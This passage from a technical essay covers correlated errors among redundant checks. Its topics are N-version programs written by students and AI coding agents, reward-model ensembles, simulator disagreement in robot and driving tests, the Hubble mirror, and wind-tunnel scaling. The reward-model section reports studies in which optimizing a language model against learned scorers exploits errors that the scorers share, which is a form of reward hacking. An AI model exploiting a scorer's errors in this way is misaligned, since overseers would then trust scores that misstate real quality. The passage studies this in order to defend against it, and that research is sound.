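Programs built with different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but only if the inputs that are hard for each method hardly overlap. According to the review *Modelling software design diversity*, there seems to be no way to justify that assumption for a real system in advance. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation between the two universities' difficulty functions in the 1986 experiment. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, but the review calls that experiment rather contrived.

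Keeping teams apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used different programs side by side in the flight controls of several aircraft, though it did not rely on them for certification. According to the review, Boeing decided against this for the 777 because separating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch wrong requirements. Similarly, a team building a second simulator may never hear about a mistake in the drone's listed mass if it isn't allowed to talk to the team that built the first.

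A second simulator that uses a very different method may still not help if it is much less accurate, because it may also fail on most of the plans the first gets wrong. An engineer choosing a second simulator has to consider both its accuracy and its difference from the first, and usually has little data on which plans either one gets wrong.

### A search goes looking for the hard inputs

All these rates are averages over random inputs, and Eckhardt and Lee's formula depends on how the inputs are drawn. Here the inputs are plans, and a simulator fails on a plan if it badly overrates it. An optimizer favors plans that its simulator overrates, which makes shared failures more likely. In the example where 1 percent of inputs are hard, two simulators both fail on one random plan in 10,000. But if a search in the lower-fidelity simulator has returned an exploit, that simulator has already failed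 on the plan, and the chance that the higher-fidelity simulator fails on it too is 1 in 10.

The result can be worse if a few plans are much harder than the others. Suppose one plan in a million has a θ of 0.9. Such plans add less than 1 percent to the joint failure rate on random plans, so random testing would hardly reveal them. Yet two separately built simulators would both overrate such a plan 81 percent of the time, and a long search may well find one.

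*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. On ordinary tests, the number of failures shared by a pair of programs was on average 2.04 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average was 3.39.

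However, this score rises with the number of tests even if the degree of overlap stays the same, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. The larger number of tests alone would raise the score from 2.04 to about 3.0, which may account for most of the increase. The study is good evidence that failures coincide on both kinds of test, but weaker evidence that they coincide more on edge cases.

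### What a vote still gains

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of a second or third program but rarely remove it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) reexamined the 1986 data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. A single program failed on an average of 698 inputs per million, while a majority of three failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed on about 1 input per million.

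They also looked at the NASA programs, which researchers had tested in six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64. The gain tended to be smaller when the individual programs were more reliable, whereas the 1986 data suggested the opposite. So engineers can't predict how much a vote will help, even with good estimates of how often each program fails alone.

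Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the original 27 programs had failures, but the 1986 table shows 21.)

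Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points are nearly in a line. Programs written by different agents in different languages contained this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible groups of three never failed. But more than half of all the individual failures came from one very bad program, whose errors a vote easily corrects. Voting did much less against the shared mistake. The figures fit 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three has a 31.3 percent chance of including at least two of those 18, and 31.3 percent of 419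 is 131, the observed average. If all the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged only about 0.3 failures.

Nogueira and colleagues measured the gain from voting as a share of what independence would allow:

(reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability alone).

Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the possible gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When the same language model wrote every program in a group, those shares fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the programming language made a smaller difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. Many of the twelve models were small or already dated, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes, but even the stronger models in the study repeated their own errors from one attempt to the next.

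When choosing between checkers, who or what wrote the program therefore seems to matter more than its form. If the team or AI model that wrote a simulator rewrites it in another language, the new version is likely to retain many of the original's errors.

### How much testing it takes to show independence

When the required reliability is very high, engineers cannot test two simulators together for long enough to establish that they don't share errors. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) explains why. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts about one joint failure in 10 billion hours. If the real rate is one in 10 million hours, the programs fail together 1,000 times as often as predicted, but a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure.

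Most plans don't need that level of safety, but the same difficulty arises with small numbers of trials. If engineers compare two simulators with reality on 100 random plans and never find both wrong, the joint failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to random plans. To learn the rate for optimized plans, the engineers would have to try some in the real world, including some that the higher-fidelity simulator rejected.

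### From programs to simulators

Many simulators are built less independently than the students' programs were. In *Climate model genealogy*, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) compared the climates simulated by models from different institutions. Most models closely resembled their predecessors, and some resembled models at other institutions with which they shared ideas or code. The researchers warn that these similarities make agreement among the models harder to interpret.

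A standard formula shows how quickly such similarity reduces the value of extra models. If n models have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent models. Twenty models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of additional models would raise this above 2.

The software experiments may understate how often simulators are wrong together, because they leave out several sources of shared error. In those experiments, the specification was correct by definition. If it had contained the wrong formula for the interceptor, all 27 programs could have followed it perfectly and the researchers would have recorded no failures. Simulators have to match reality, and separate teams often use the same textbooks, measurements and scoring rules, any of which could be wrong.

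In another respect, Knight and Leveson's results may overstate the risk that two simulators will both pass a bad plan, because they counted a joint failure whenever two programs were both wrong, even if their wrong results differed. A bad plan passes only if both simulators score it well. Two simulators that are wrong about a plan in different ways will usually give it different scores, which an engineer can notice.

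Engineers also don't pick the higher-fidelity model at random from the programs that teams might write. They usually choose it because it includes something that the lower-fidelity model leaves out, which should reduce the overlap for the errors they know about. But they often build it by adding detail to the lower-fidelity model, as with the wheeled robot's two simulators, and then it keeps everything they didn't change. Eckhardt and Lee's theory doesn't describe either case exactly, but the basic formula for two methods still shows that engineers should look for plans that are hard for both.

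### Learned checkers

The same question arises for reward models, which learn from human judgements how to score a language model's answers. To make exploitation harder, researchers can score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. When they used such a combined score to select the best of many answers, exploitation nearly disappeared. But they measured real quality with a larger reward model, so they would not have detected an error that it shared with the ensemble.

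Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied how much the ensemble members had in common. In some ensembles, the members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for the final training. In others, each member was pretrained separately. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better than shared pretraining. Neither kind stopped the exploitation completely, because every member made similar errors on some answers. This is roughly what we would expect from the theory of hard inputs, since all the members had learned from the same human judgements.

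Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how to measure such dependence in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which examines the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Earlier studies had found that models agree much more than their accuracy alone would predict. When Jo and colleagues also accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

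This doesn't make the models safer as checks on each other. If two models both accept a wrong answer because the question is hard, the wrong answer still gets through. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, Jo and colleagues removed the variance of θ before looking for dependence, but that variance makes joint failures common.

Their other experiment shows that the explanation also depends on which models are compared. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, because the calculation counted any question they all got wrong as hard. As the researchers added models from other companies, some of the correlation reappeared. A checker from a different family may therefore catch errors in plans that are hard for only one family of models, but if a plan is hard for every available model, only a comparison with reality will catch the error.

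## Disagreement between models as a warning sign

Comparing two models can't reveal an error that they share, but it can reveal an error that only one of them makes. The difference between a plan's two scores is

cheap score − expensive score = (T + S + A) − (T + S + B) = A − B.

When we subtract one model's prediction from the other's, the real value T and the shared error S cancel. The difference is 7 for plan Q, the quadcopter's flight into the table leg, and 0 for plan R, the short cut under the shelf. A large difference shows that at least one model has made an error of its own, but a small one is no evidence against a shared error, however large.

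### How large a drop to expect

Because of the optimizer's curse, the plans that score best in a lower-fidelity simulator usually score lower in a higher-fidelity one, even when nothing unusual has happened. An engineer therefore needs to know how large a drop is normal before treating one as a warning.

In the earlier example, T, S and A each have a standard deviation of 1, B has a standard deviation of 0.3, and all four average zero. The low-fidelity scores have a variance of 3, of which T + S accounts for 2. A plan with a low-fidelity score of 4 should therefore have a high-fidelity score of about 4 × 2/3 = 2.67. Given the low-fidelity score, T + S still has a variance of 0.67 and B adds 0.09, so the high-fidelity score has a standard deviation of 0.87 around that estimate.

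| Expensive score | Drop from 4 | Chance of a score this low or lower | Estimated A | Estimated S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 94% | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 65% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 9% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6% | 3.2 | 0.4 |

A score of 3 is unremarkable. A score of 0.5 is suspicious, since only about one such plan in 160 should do so badly.

The estimated shared error is largest in the top row, where the models agree perfectly. If the lower-fidelity model's own error doesn't account for its score of 4, the real value (T) and the shared error (S) must. Their estimates are equal because T and S have the same standard deviation here. Agreement at a high score raises the estimate of the plan's real value, but it also raises the estimate of the shared error.

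An engineer would probably reject a plan that scored 0.5 without calculating anything, but the size of the drop in score is also evidence about the models. If three plans on a shortlist of ten fall that far, either the lower-fidelity model's errors are larger than the engineer assumed or the higher-fidelity simulator has a fault. Either problem would also affect the other seven plans.

Random plans are a poor basis for setting the alarm threshold. Across random plans, the difference between the two models' scores averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1.04, so an engineer might investigate any drop of more than twice that, or 2.09 points. Only about 2 percent of random plans drop that far, but 19 percent of plans with a lower-fidelity score of 4 do, even when the models have only their ordinary errors. The expected drop in this example is a third of the lower-fidelity score, so no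 single threshold suits every plan.

An engineer can do better by predicting the high-fidelity score from the low-fidelity score and looking for plans that fall well below the prediction. Fitting that prediction to random plans would work if all the errors were normally distributed, but only about one random plan in 100 has a low-fidelity score of 4 or more, and errors among top-scoring plans can follow a different pattern, as they did in the genetic circuits. A safer method is to run several separate searches, score their winners in both models and measure the usual drop between the two scores. Some of the winners may be exploits, which would make the threshold too lenient, so the engineer should use the median drop and examine the largest drops individually.

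### Learning where the simulator is wrong

The *transferability approach*, which Mouret and colleagues applied to the four-legged walking robot described in the first section, uses disagreement during the search. A few real trials show how far to trust the simulation for all the other gaits.

The program describes each gait by a few features of its simulated behaviour and predicts its discrepancy from the discrepancies measured for gaits with similar features, for example by taking a weighted average. Suppose one tested gait fell 900 mm short of its simulated distance and another fell 100 mm short, and a new gait's features are three times as far from the first gait's as from the second's. With weights of 1/distance², the new gait's predicted discrepancy is (900/9 + 100)/(1/9 + 1) = 180 mm. The program can therefore favour it over gaits that resemble the first one, without the real trial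 that backtracking would have required.

The search treats a good simulated score and a small predicted discrepancy as separate goals, so nobody has to set a discrepancy threshold for raising an alarm. At the end, the engineer chooses among controllers that range from fast but doubtful to slow but predictable. However, if the program measures only the size of the discrepancy, the search also avoids controllers that would do better in reality than in simulation.

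*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) reports using the approach to collect many different walking gaits in a single search. In *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied it to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot. They added the predicted quality of transfer to several other goals tested only in simulation.

In all these cases the better source was a physical robot, so the discrepancy was the low-fidelity score minus T, or S + A. This includes any error a second simulator would have shared. If a higher-fidelity simulator replaced the robot, the discrepancy would shrink to A − B, and the search would favour plan R over a plan that didn't exploit simulator errors but on which the two models differed slightly.

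### Driving tests in two or three simulators

A physical car is harder to test repeatedly than a small walking robot, so researchers who test driving software often compare simulators with each other. They search for roads on which the software steers the car out of its lane. Here the plan is a test road, which scores well if the car fails, and an exploit is a road on which the car fails only because of a quirk in the simulator. An engineer who trusts such a failure will try to fix a fault the software doesn't have.

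Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call their pair of simulators *digital siblings*. BeamNG models a vehicle as a deformable mesh of springs and masses, while Udacity treats it as a rigid body. The researchers searched for difficult roads in each simulator separately, then ran each simulator's roads in the other as well. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpest curve, calculated how often the car failed in each group in each simulator, and multiplied the two failure rates. If the car fails on 80 percent of a group's roads in BeamNG and 10 percent in Udacity, the combined figure is 8 percent. A group therefore gets a high figure only if the car fails often in both simulators.

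The product of the two simulators' failure rates predicted failures in a third simulator, Donkey, which models a particular 1:16-scale electric car, better than either rate did alone. The product is useful for ranking groups of roads, but it is a poor estimate of the real failure rate. If both simulators correctly show that the car fails half the time, the product is 25 percent.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, object that in this design each search runs in only one simulator, so it can spend much of its time refining roads that fail nowhere else. Their method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators during the search and pursues four goals at once:

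- a large departure from the centre of the lane in the first simulator;
- a large departure in the second;
- a small difference between the two departures;
- a road unlike those already tried.

The researchers searched for failures in three lane-keeping networks using every pair of the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, then used the third simulator to check the failures. A failure counted as valid only if it recurred there in all five repeat runs, because the same road in the same simulator can produce a pass one time and a failure the next.

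On average, 70 percent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65 percent for digital siblings and 47 percent for searches in one simulator. The comparison with one-simulator searches favors MultiSim, because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur only in the third, while a failure from a one-simulator search had to recur in both of the others. If each additional simulator independently confirmed 70 percent of failures, 49 percent would recur in both, close to the measured 47. For one of the networks, DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair did. For another, TCP, which uses a planned route as well as camera images, two of the three pairs found significantly more valid failures than either of their simulators did alone.

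How reliably a failure shared by two simulators also appeared in a third depended on the software under test, too. Failures that appeared in both BeamNG and Donkey also appeared in Udacity 99 percent of the time for DAVE-2, but only 25 percent of the time for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, whose shared failures were confirmed 80 percent of the time. An engineer who chose a pair based on the DAVE-2 results would have chosen the wrong one for TCP.

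Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict disagreement from the shape of a road, much as the transferability approach predicts discrepancies from the features of a gait. For DAVE-2, they used 580 roads where BeamNG and Donkey had agreed and 572 where the two simulators had disagreed. The search could then skip roads where the classifier predicted disagreement. It found about as many valid failures as it did without the classifier and reached the first one sooner.

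The researchers assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect in the software. But they had matched the scenery in the simulators, with an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, and Udacity and Donkey use the same game engine. A failure caused by that scenery could appear in all three and count as a real defect.

The opposite mistake, dismissing a real failure, matters more for safety. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity. The rule for valid failures excludes that road, although nobody knows what a real car would do there. Requiring agreement is sensible for deciding which failures to fix first, but a failure in one simulator is still a reason to look more closely before the car goes on a public road.

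### The Hubble mirror

In the driving tests, the researchers treated all the simulators as equals. More often, engineers trust one model more than the other and may explain away a disagreement they should have investigated. The best-documented case is the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, which went into orbit in April 1990 and could not produce sharp images. *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (NASA, 1990) describes how this happened.

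Opticians at the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, shaped the 2.4-metre mirror by repeatedly testing it and polishing away the errors the test showed. They tested it with a new design of *null corrector*, made of two small mirrors and a lens. A null corrector is an optical device that makes a mirror of exactly the right shape look like a simple sphere, so any remaining pattern indicates an error. By its measurements, the finished mirror was accurate to within 0.014 of a wavelength of the laser light, better than the contract required.

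The lens in the null corrector was 1.3 mm out of place. To set the spacing, a technician had to bounce a beam of light off the end of a measuring rod. A cap covered the end of the rod except for a small hole, but some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away, and the beam apparently bounced off the cap instead. The adjusting screws then couldn't move the lens far enough, so somebody inserted spacers to make room. The opticians then polished the mirror very accurately to the wrong shape. The error in the reflected light was about 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the tolerance.

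Two other devices showed the error before launch. One was an older kind of null corrector made only of lenses. The opticians had used it for the early shaping, and in May 1981 they used it again to measure the curvature near the centre of the finished mirror. It produced a curved pattern that indicated an error in the mirror, but they were interested only in the inner part of the pattern and believed the device itself was slightly wrong. The other was an *inverse null corrector*, which simulated a perfect mirror. They swung it under the main device at the beginning and end of each test session to check the alignment. It should have produced straight lines, but they were curved every time, and the staff blamed spacing errors in the inverse corrector.

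Perkin-Elmer's engineers regarded the main device as "certified" and the other two as "uncertified", although nobody had defined the terms and the investigators found no record of any certification. The other two were less precise than the main device was supposed to be. But the investigators calculated that the lens-only device was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the inverse corrector to 0.14, so the error was about 20 times the uncertainty of the first and three times that of the second. An instrument can be precise enough to detect an error of almost half a wavelength even if it is too crude to confirm that a mirror is accurate to a hundredth of one.

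The same confusion had ruled out other checks. A full test of the assembled telescope at the specified accuracy would have cost about as much as the optical assembly, and the managers believed that a less accurate test would be meaningless. Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror with different test equipment, but nobody used the mirror or the equipment for comparison. Some of the technical staff were deeply worried about the conflicting results, but there is no sign that their concerns got beyond their division.

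The main device's good reading was no evidence of its accuracy, because the opticians had polished the mirror until the reading was almost zero. The reading was the sum of the mirror's error and the device's error, so any error in the device would leave the mirror with an equal and opposite one. In the same way, a high score from a low-fidelity model is little evidence of that model's accuracy once a search has maximized the score. When two models disagree, engineers should therefore first suspect the one that guided the search. For most plans in this field that is the low-fidelity model, though for the mirror it was the most trusted and supposedly most precise instrument in the building.

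### Rejecting, investigating or running a small test

A disagreement shows that one model is wrong, but not which one. The engineer can drop the plan, look for the cause, or settle the question with a physical test.

Dropping the plan does the least harm when the shortlist contains others that are nearly as good. It is also the usual response, since a filter does it automatically. But if the higher-fidelity model is wrong, the engineer loses a good plan and, more seriously, keeps using a faulty check on all the others. A filter that discards plans without recording how far their scores fell will never reveal such a fault.

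Investigating a disagreement takes experts' time, but it can lead to a fix that improves a model for every later plan. One method is to remove the differences between the models one at a time. If the engineer reruns plan Q in the low-fidelity model with shorter time steps and the score falls from 8 to 1, the long steps were the cause. A third model can also help. If it agrees with the low-fidelity model and conflicts with the high-fidelity one, the high-fidelity model is more likely to be wrong, unless the other two share an error. Perkin-Elmer should have looked more closely at its main device, because both secondary devices conflicted with it.

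The investigators in 1990 combined these methods. They repeated the inverse-corrector test and got almost the same pattern as in 1982. They checked whether the lens was backwards, made of the wrong glass or in the wrong position. They then measured the spacing with light and with a physical rod, and calculated that a 1.3 mm error would produce the blur in the telescope's images. Burrows (1991) reports in *Hubble Space Telescope optics* that four independent methods gave consistent values for the mirror's shape, so engineers could design corrective optics with confidence.

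A small physical test is the best choice when the plan looks much better than the alternatives or when nobody can find the cause of the disagreement. The test needs only enough accuracy to tell the two predictions apart. If the models' scores for a plan are 4 and 0.5, and one of them is right, a test whose error has a standard deviation of 1 will point to the wrong score only about 4 percent of the time. To test plan Q, an engineer could fly the drone at a foam table leg.

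Physical tests can also reveal errors that the models share, which comparing the models can't. If a plan scores 4 and 3 in the two models but 0 in the physical test, the models probably share an error. An engineer who tests only the plans on which the models disagree will seldom find these errors, because they don't affect where the models disagree. Some physical tests should therefore go to plans that scored well in both models.

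## Wind tunnels and the errors of scale

Aircraft designers often check a shape by testing a small metal model of it in a wind tunnel, which serves as the higher-fidelity simulator. Because real gas flows past the metal, the test includes effects that nobody thought to program into the calculations. But the gas is not in the same condition as the air around a full-size aircraft, so the test can also give wrong results, sometimes with the same errors as the calculations it is meant to check.

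### Mach number and Reynolds number

Two numbers largely determine how air flows around a given shape. The *Mach number* is the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound. It governs how strongly the air is compressed and whether shock waves form. The *Reynolds number* compares the momentum of the moving air with the friction inside it:

Re = ρVL / μ.

Here ρ is the air's density, V is its speed, μ is its viscosity, and L is a length, usually the wing's *chord* (the distance from its front edge to its back edge). The flow pattern around a model is the same as around the aircraft if the two have the same shape, both numbers match, and the gas responds to heating in the same way.

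The Mach number does not depend on size, so a tunnel can match it by blowing air at the right speed. The Reynolds number is harder to match because L shrinks with the model. The Common Research Model, a public airliner shape from NASA and Boeing, shows how large the mismatch is. Its wing has an average chord of 7.0 metres, and NASA has tested a copy at 2.4 percent scale, according to a workshop summary from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, AIAA (2025). Suppose engineers test a copy of that size at Mach 0.85, using ordinary air that is at one atmosphere and 27 °C before the tunnel accelerates it.

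| | Airliner at 11 km | Model in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Air density (kg/m³) | 0.364 | 0.840 |
| Speed (m/s) | 251 | 276 |
| Chord (m) | 7.0 | 0.168 |
| Viscosity (kg/m·s) | 1.42 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mach number | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Reynolds number | 45 million | 2.35 million |

The model's Reynolds number is about one-nineteenth of the airliner's. The airliner is 42 times as large, but the air in the tunnel is denser than the air at cruising height. Blowing the air 19 times faster would raise the Mach number to about 16. A model large enough to match the Reynolds number would have a wingspan of 27 metres, nearly half the airliner's. Air at 19 times the pressure would match both numbers but would also push on the model 19 times as hard. Ordinary tunnels therefore match the Mach number and run at a low Reynolds number.

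### What a low Reynolds number changes

Friction slows the air next to a wing and creates a thin *boundary layer*. Near the front of the wing this layer is *laminar*, flowing in smooth sheets, and further back it becomes *turbulent*. At a low Reynolds number, the layer becomes turbulent further back along the chord, and the turbulent part is thicker relative to the wing. In a common approximation, this relative thickness is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the Reynolds number. If the boundary layers on the airliner and on the model in the table were both turbulent from the front edge, the model's would be about 1.8 times as thick relative to the chord.

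The boundary layer *separates* where it stops following the surface and leaves slow, swirling air behind it. This happens when pressure rises too steeply along the wing, and a thick layer generally separates sooner. At cruising speed, air over the top of an airliner's wing moves faster than sound, then slows abruptly through a shock wave, where the pressure jumps.

Separation near the back edge can move that shock. Cahill and Connor (1979), in *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation and Extrapolation to Flight*, explain that the pressure jump across the shock has to fit both the fast flow ahead of it and the pressure behind it. Separation lowers the pressure at the back edge, so the shock moves forward to where a smaller jump is enough. In one tunnel test, engineers fitted small vanes at 70 percent of the chord. The vanes removed the separation, and the shock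 moved even though it was upstream of them.

Engineers can glue a *trip strip*, a narrow band of grit, near the front of a model's wing to make the boundary layer turbulent early, so that it is turbulent over nearly the same part of the wing as in flight. They then assume that the layer's extra thickness doesn't matter much. This is reasonable while the flow stays attached, but the assumption can fail badly when a shock causes separation.

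### Shock waves on the C-141

The C-141, an American military transport of the 1960s, is the best-known example. Cahill and Connor report that shocks on its wing were up to 20 percent of the chord further back in flight than in the wind tunnel.

Loving's *Wind-Tunnel–Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow* describes the same discrepancy on an unnamed cargo transport. At Mach 0.75, with no supersonic flow over the wing, the pressures in the tunnel and in flight followed nearly the same pattern. At Mach 0.85, the shock was about 20 percent of the chord further back in flight than in the tunnel. A comparison at only the lower speed would have given engineers good reason to trust the tunnel, but no warning of the discrepancy at the higher speed.

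With the shock further back, the lift acted further back and pushed the nose down more strongly than wind tunnel tests had predicted. *The National Transonic Facility* (Wahls, 2001) reports that the load on the wing was also significantly higher. Cahill and Connor point out that such differences can be greatest at high speed and high lift, the conditions that determine how strong the wing must be.

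Loving and others at NASA first tested several distributions of wing twist and found that differences in how the wings flexed explained little. They then moved the trip strip on a model back from 7.5 to 50 percent of the chord, which gave the turbulent layer less distance to thicken, and the shock moved back. When they removed the strip, the shock moved almost to its position in flight, and the calculated relative thickness of the layer at the back edge of the wing equalled that on the full-size aircraft.

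At an angle close to cruise, removing the strip also raised the ratio of lift to drag by about 20 percent compared with the usual forward strip. Part of that gain may have been false, because the model now had more laminar flow, which causes less friction than turbulent flow. But an engineer who compared wings using only the forward strip could have rejected a good one.

Engineers who move the strip back assume that the thickness at the back edge determines where the shock sits, that they can calculate the thickness in flight beforehand, and that the longer laminar stretch does not disturb the shock. Loving found the match when the flight data were already available, and recommended testing with the strip in several places to see how much the result depends on its position.

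Another remedy is to test at several Reynolds numbers and extrapolate the trend to flight conditions. In 1975 Lockheed tested a half-model of the C-141 at Reynolds numbers ranging from those of ordinary tunnels to those of the real aircraft. Once engineers allowed for small differences in the wing's angle to the air, the Reynolds number explained the entire discrepancy. However, the curves had such different shapes that no simple extrapolation from low Reynolds numbers would have predicted the results at high ones.

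Cahill and Connor found a more regular pattern when they plotted the pressure at the back edge against a measure of the shock's strength. As the Reynolds number rose, the curve kept its shape but shifted towards stronger shocks. An engineer could therefore measure the curve in an ordinary tunnel and shift it by the amount seen on earlier aircraft. The method worked for the C-141 and the larger C-5A. A third, more modern wing needed an extra term for the shock's position, and the data still scattered considerably at one of the three places measured along its span. The method assumes that a new wing will shift in the same way as the old ones, which is least certain for an unusual design.

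In this case the known error was in the tunnel. Wahls quotes a foreword from NATO's aerospace research group that attributed costly shortcomings in several aircraft to tunnels with too low a Reynolds number and to the lack of adequate theory. A good calculation at the flight Reynolds number would have disagreed with the tunnel, so the error counts as level-specific (B), but no such calculation existed. Any structural calculation that took its loads from the tunnel would have inherited the error and agreed with the tunnel results.

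Wahls lists other surprises, in which aircraft performed better or worse than predicted. The C-5A could cruise faster than predicted because its drag began to rise at a higher speed in flight than in the tunnel. On the DC-10 airliner, lowering the outer ailerons slightly was supposed to improve performance but brought no benefit in flight, so that change resembles an exploit. Wahls traces some of these discrepancies to low Reynolds numbers.

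### The Space Shuttle's body flap

On the Space Shuttle's first return from orbit, in 1981, the nose pitched up more strongly than predicted. The Shuttle corrected this with its body flap, a hinged panel under the tail. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) reports that the flap had to deflect twice as far as expected. At about Mach 24, it was deflected 16 degrees.

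The discrepancy in the *pitching-moment coefficient*, which measures the turning effect of the air independently of size and air pressure, was about 0.03. Engineers had compiled the predictions in a data book from many hours of wind-tunnel tests. An advisory group had scaled the results to flight by Reynolds number up to Mach 15, and above that by a related quantity that also includes the Mach number. The engineers knew that very hot air might behave differently, but their data on it were uncertain, so they widened the book's tolerances without changing its predictions.

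At entry speeds, the shock wave in front of the Shuttle makes the air so hot that its molecules break apart. This lowers γ, the *ratio of specific heats*, which describes how a gas's pressure and temperature change when it is compressed or expands. Brauckmann and colleagues calculated that γ fell from 1.4 in the undisturbed air to about 1.14 near the Shuttle's surface. The rear of the Shuttle's underside curves away from the flow, so the air expands there and its pressure drops. With a lower γ, the pressure drops further, so the air pushes up less on the tail and the nose rises.

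The researchers separated this effect from that of the Mach number. They calculated the pressures at Mach 10 and Mach 24 with γ fixed at 1.4, and found only a small difference. When they added the chemistry of hot air at Mach 24, the pressure under the tail changed much more. On the flap, the higher Mach number raised the pressure and the lower γ reduced it, but the Mach number had the larger effect.

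Tests with other gases support this explanation. A helium tunnel closely matched the flight's Mach and Reynolds numbers, but helium has a γ of 1.67, and the measured nose-down moment was much too strong. Another tunnel ran at only Mach 6 but used carbon tetrafluoride, a heavy gas with a γ of around 1.15 near the model. Compared with air, this gas shifted the coefficient nose-up by 0.029 with the flap flat and by 0.027 with the flap deflected 16.3 degrees, almost exactly the discrepancy seen in flight.

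Calculations with hot-air chemistry gave a shift of 0.028 with the flap deflected. Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene (1994), in *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap*, calculated forces and moments within 5 percent of those measured in flight and a flap angle within 10 percent. But with the flap flat, the calculated shift was 0.040, well above the heavy-gas result. Brauckmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the two calculated shifts to the flap working better in flight than in the tunnel, but an earlier analysis of flight data had found that the data book predicted the flap's effect correctly. The researchers also knew the flight result before making these calculations, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

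Here the design method and the tunnel did share the error. The data book was in effect a surrogate fitted to the tunnel results, so checking a simulation based on it against the same tunnels could not have revealed the missing effect. A separate calculation would have helped only if it included the chemistry. Even a very accurate calculation with γ fixed at 1.4 would have given nearly the same pressures as the air tunnels and seemed to confirm them. The tunnels' good record at lower speeds was not a reliable guide either, because the air at those speeds was not hot enough for the effect to be large. Only the prediction's wider tolerances allowed for the effect.

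### Cold nitrogen and high pressure

Hot air is a problem for spacecraft, but for airliners the main mismatch is in the Reynolds number, and cooling the gas reduces it. Mason, in *Transonic Aerodynamics Wind Tunnel Testing Considerations*, gives the approximate rule for a particular gas:

Re is proportional to p · M · L / T^1.4,

where p is the pressure, M the Mach number and T the absolute temperature. Cold gas is denser and less viscous. Sound also travels more slowly in it, so the fan needs less power to reach a given Mach number. At a fixed Mach number, the force of the air on the model depends on the pressure but not on the temperature.

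In the earlier example, cooling the gas from 27 °C to −157 °C multiplies the Reynolds number by (300/116.5)^1.4, or about 3.8. Raising the pressure to 5.1 atmospheres supplies the rest of the factor of 19. The gas then pushes on the model about five times as hard as in the ordinary tunnel, instead of 19 times.

NASA's National Transonic Facility, which began operating in 1984, uses both methods. It blows nitrogen through a test section 2.5 metres square at up to 8.5 atmospheres, and usually runs between −157 and 49 °C. Wahls gives its highest Reynolds number as 146 million per foot of model at Mach 1. The small wing in the example has a chord of 0.55 feet, so its Reynolds number would be about 80 million, well above the airliner's 45 million. The European Transonic Windtunnel works on the same principle at lower pressures.

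The walls of these tunnels still confine the flow, and the support that holds the model disturbs the air around it. The flow entering the test section is also never perfectly even. High pressure also bends the model. At 5.1 atmospheres, the air presses on the small wing about 14 times as hard as on the real wing at cruising height, and the two wings differ in stiffness, so their shapes under load can differ. Engineers can measure this effect because the tunnel controls pressure and temperature separately. They can change the temperature at constant pressure to alter the Reynolds number while keeping the load on the model almost the same, or change both together to alter the load at a constant Reynolds number.

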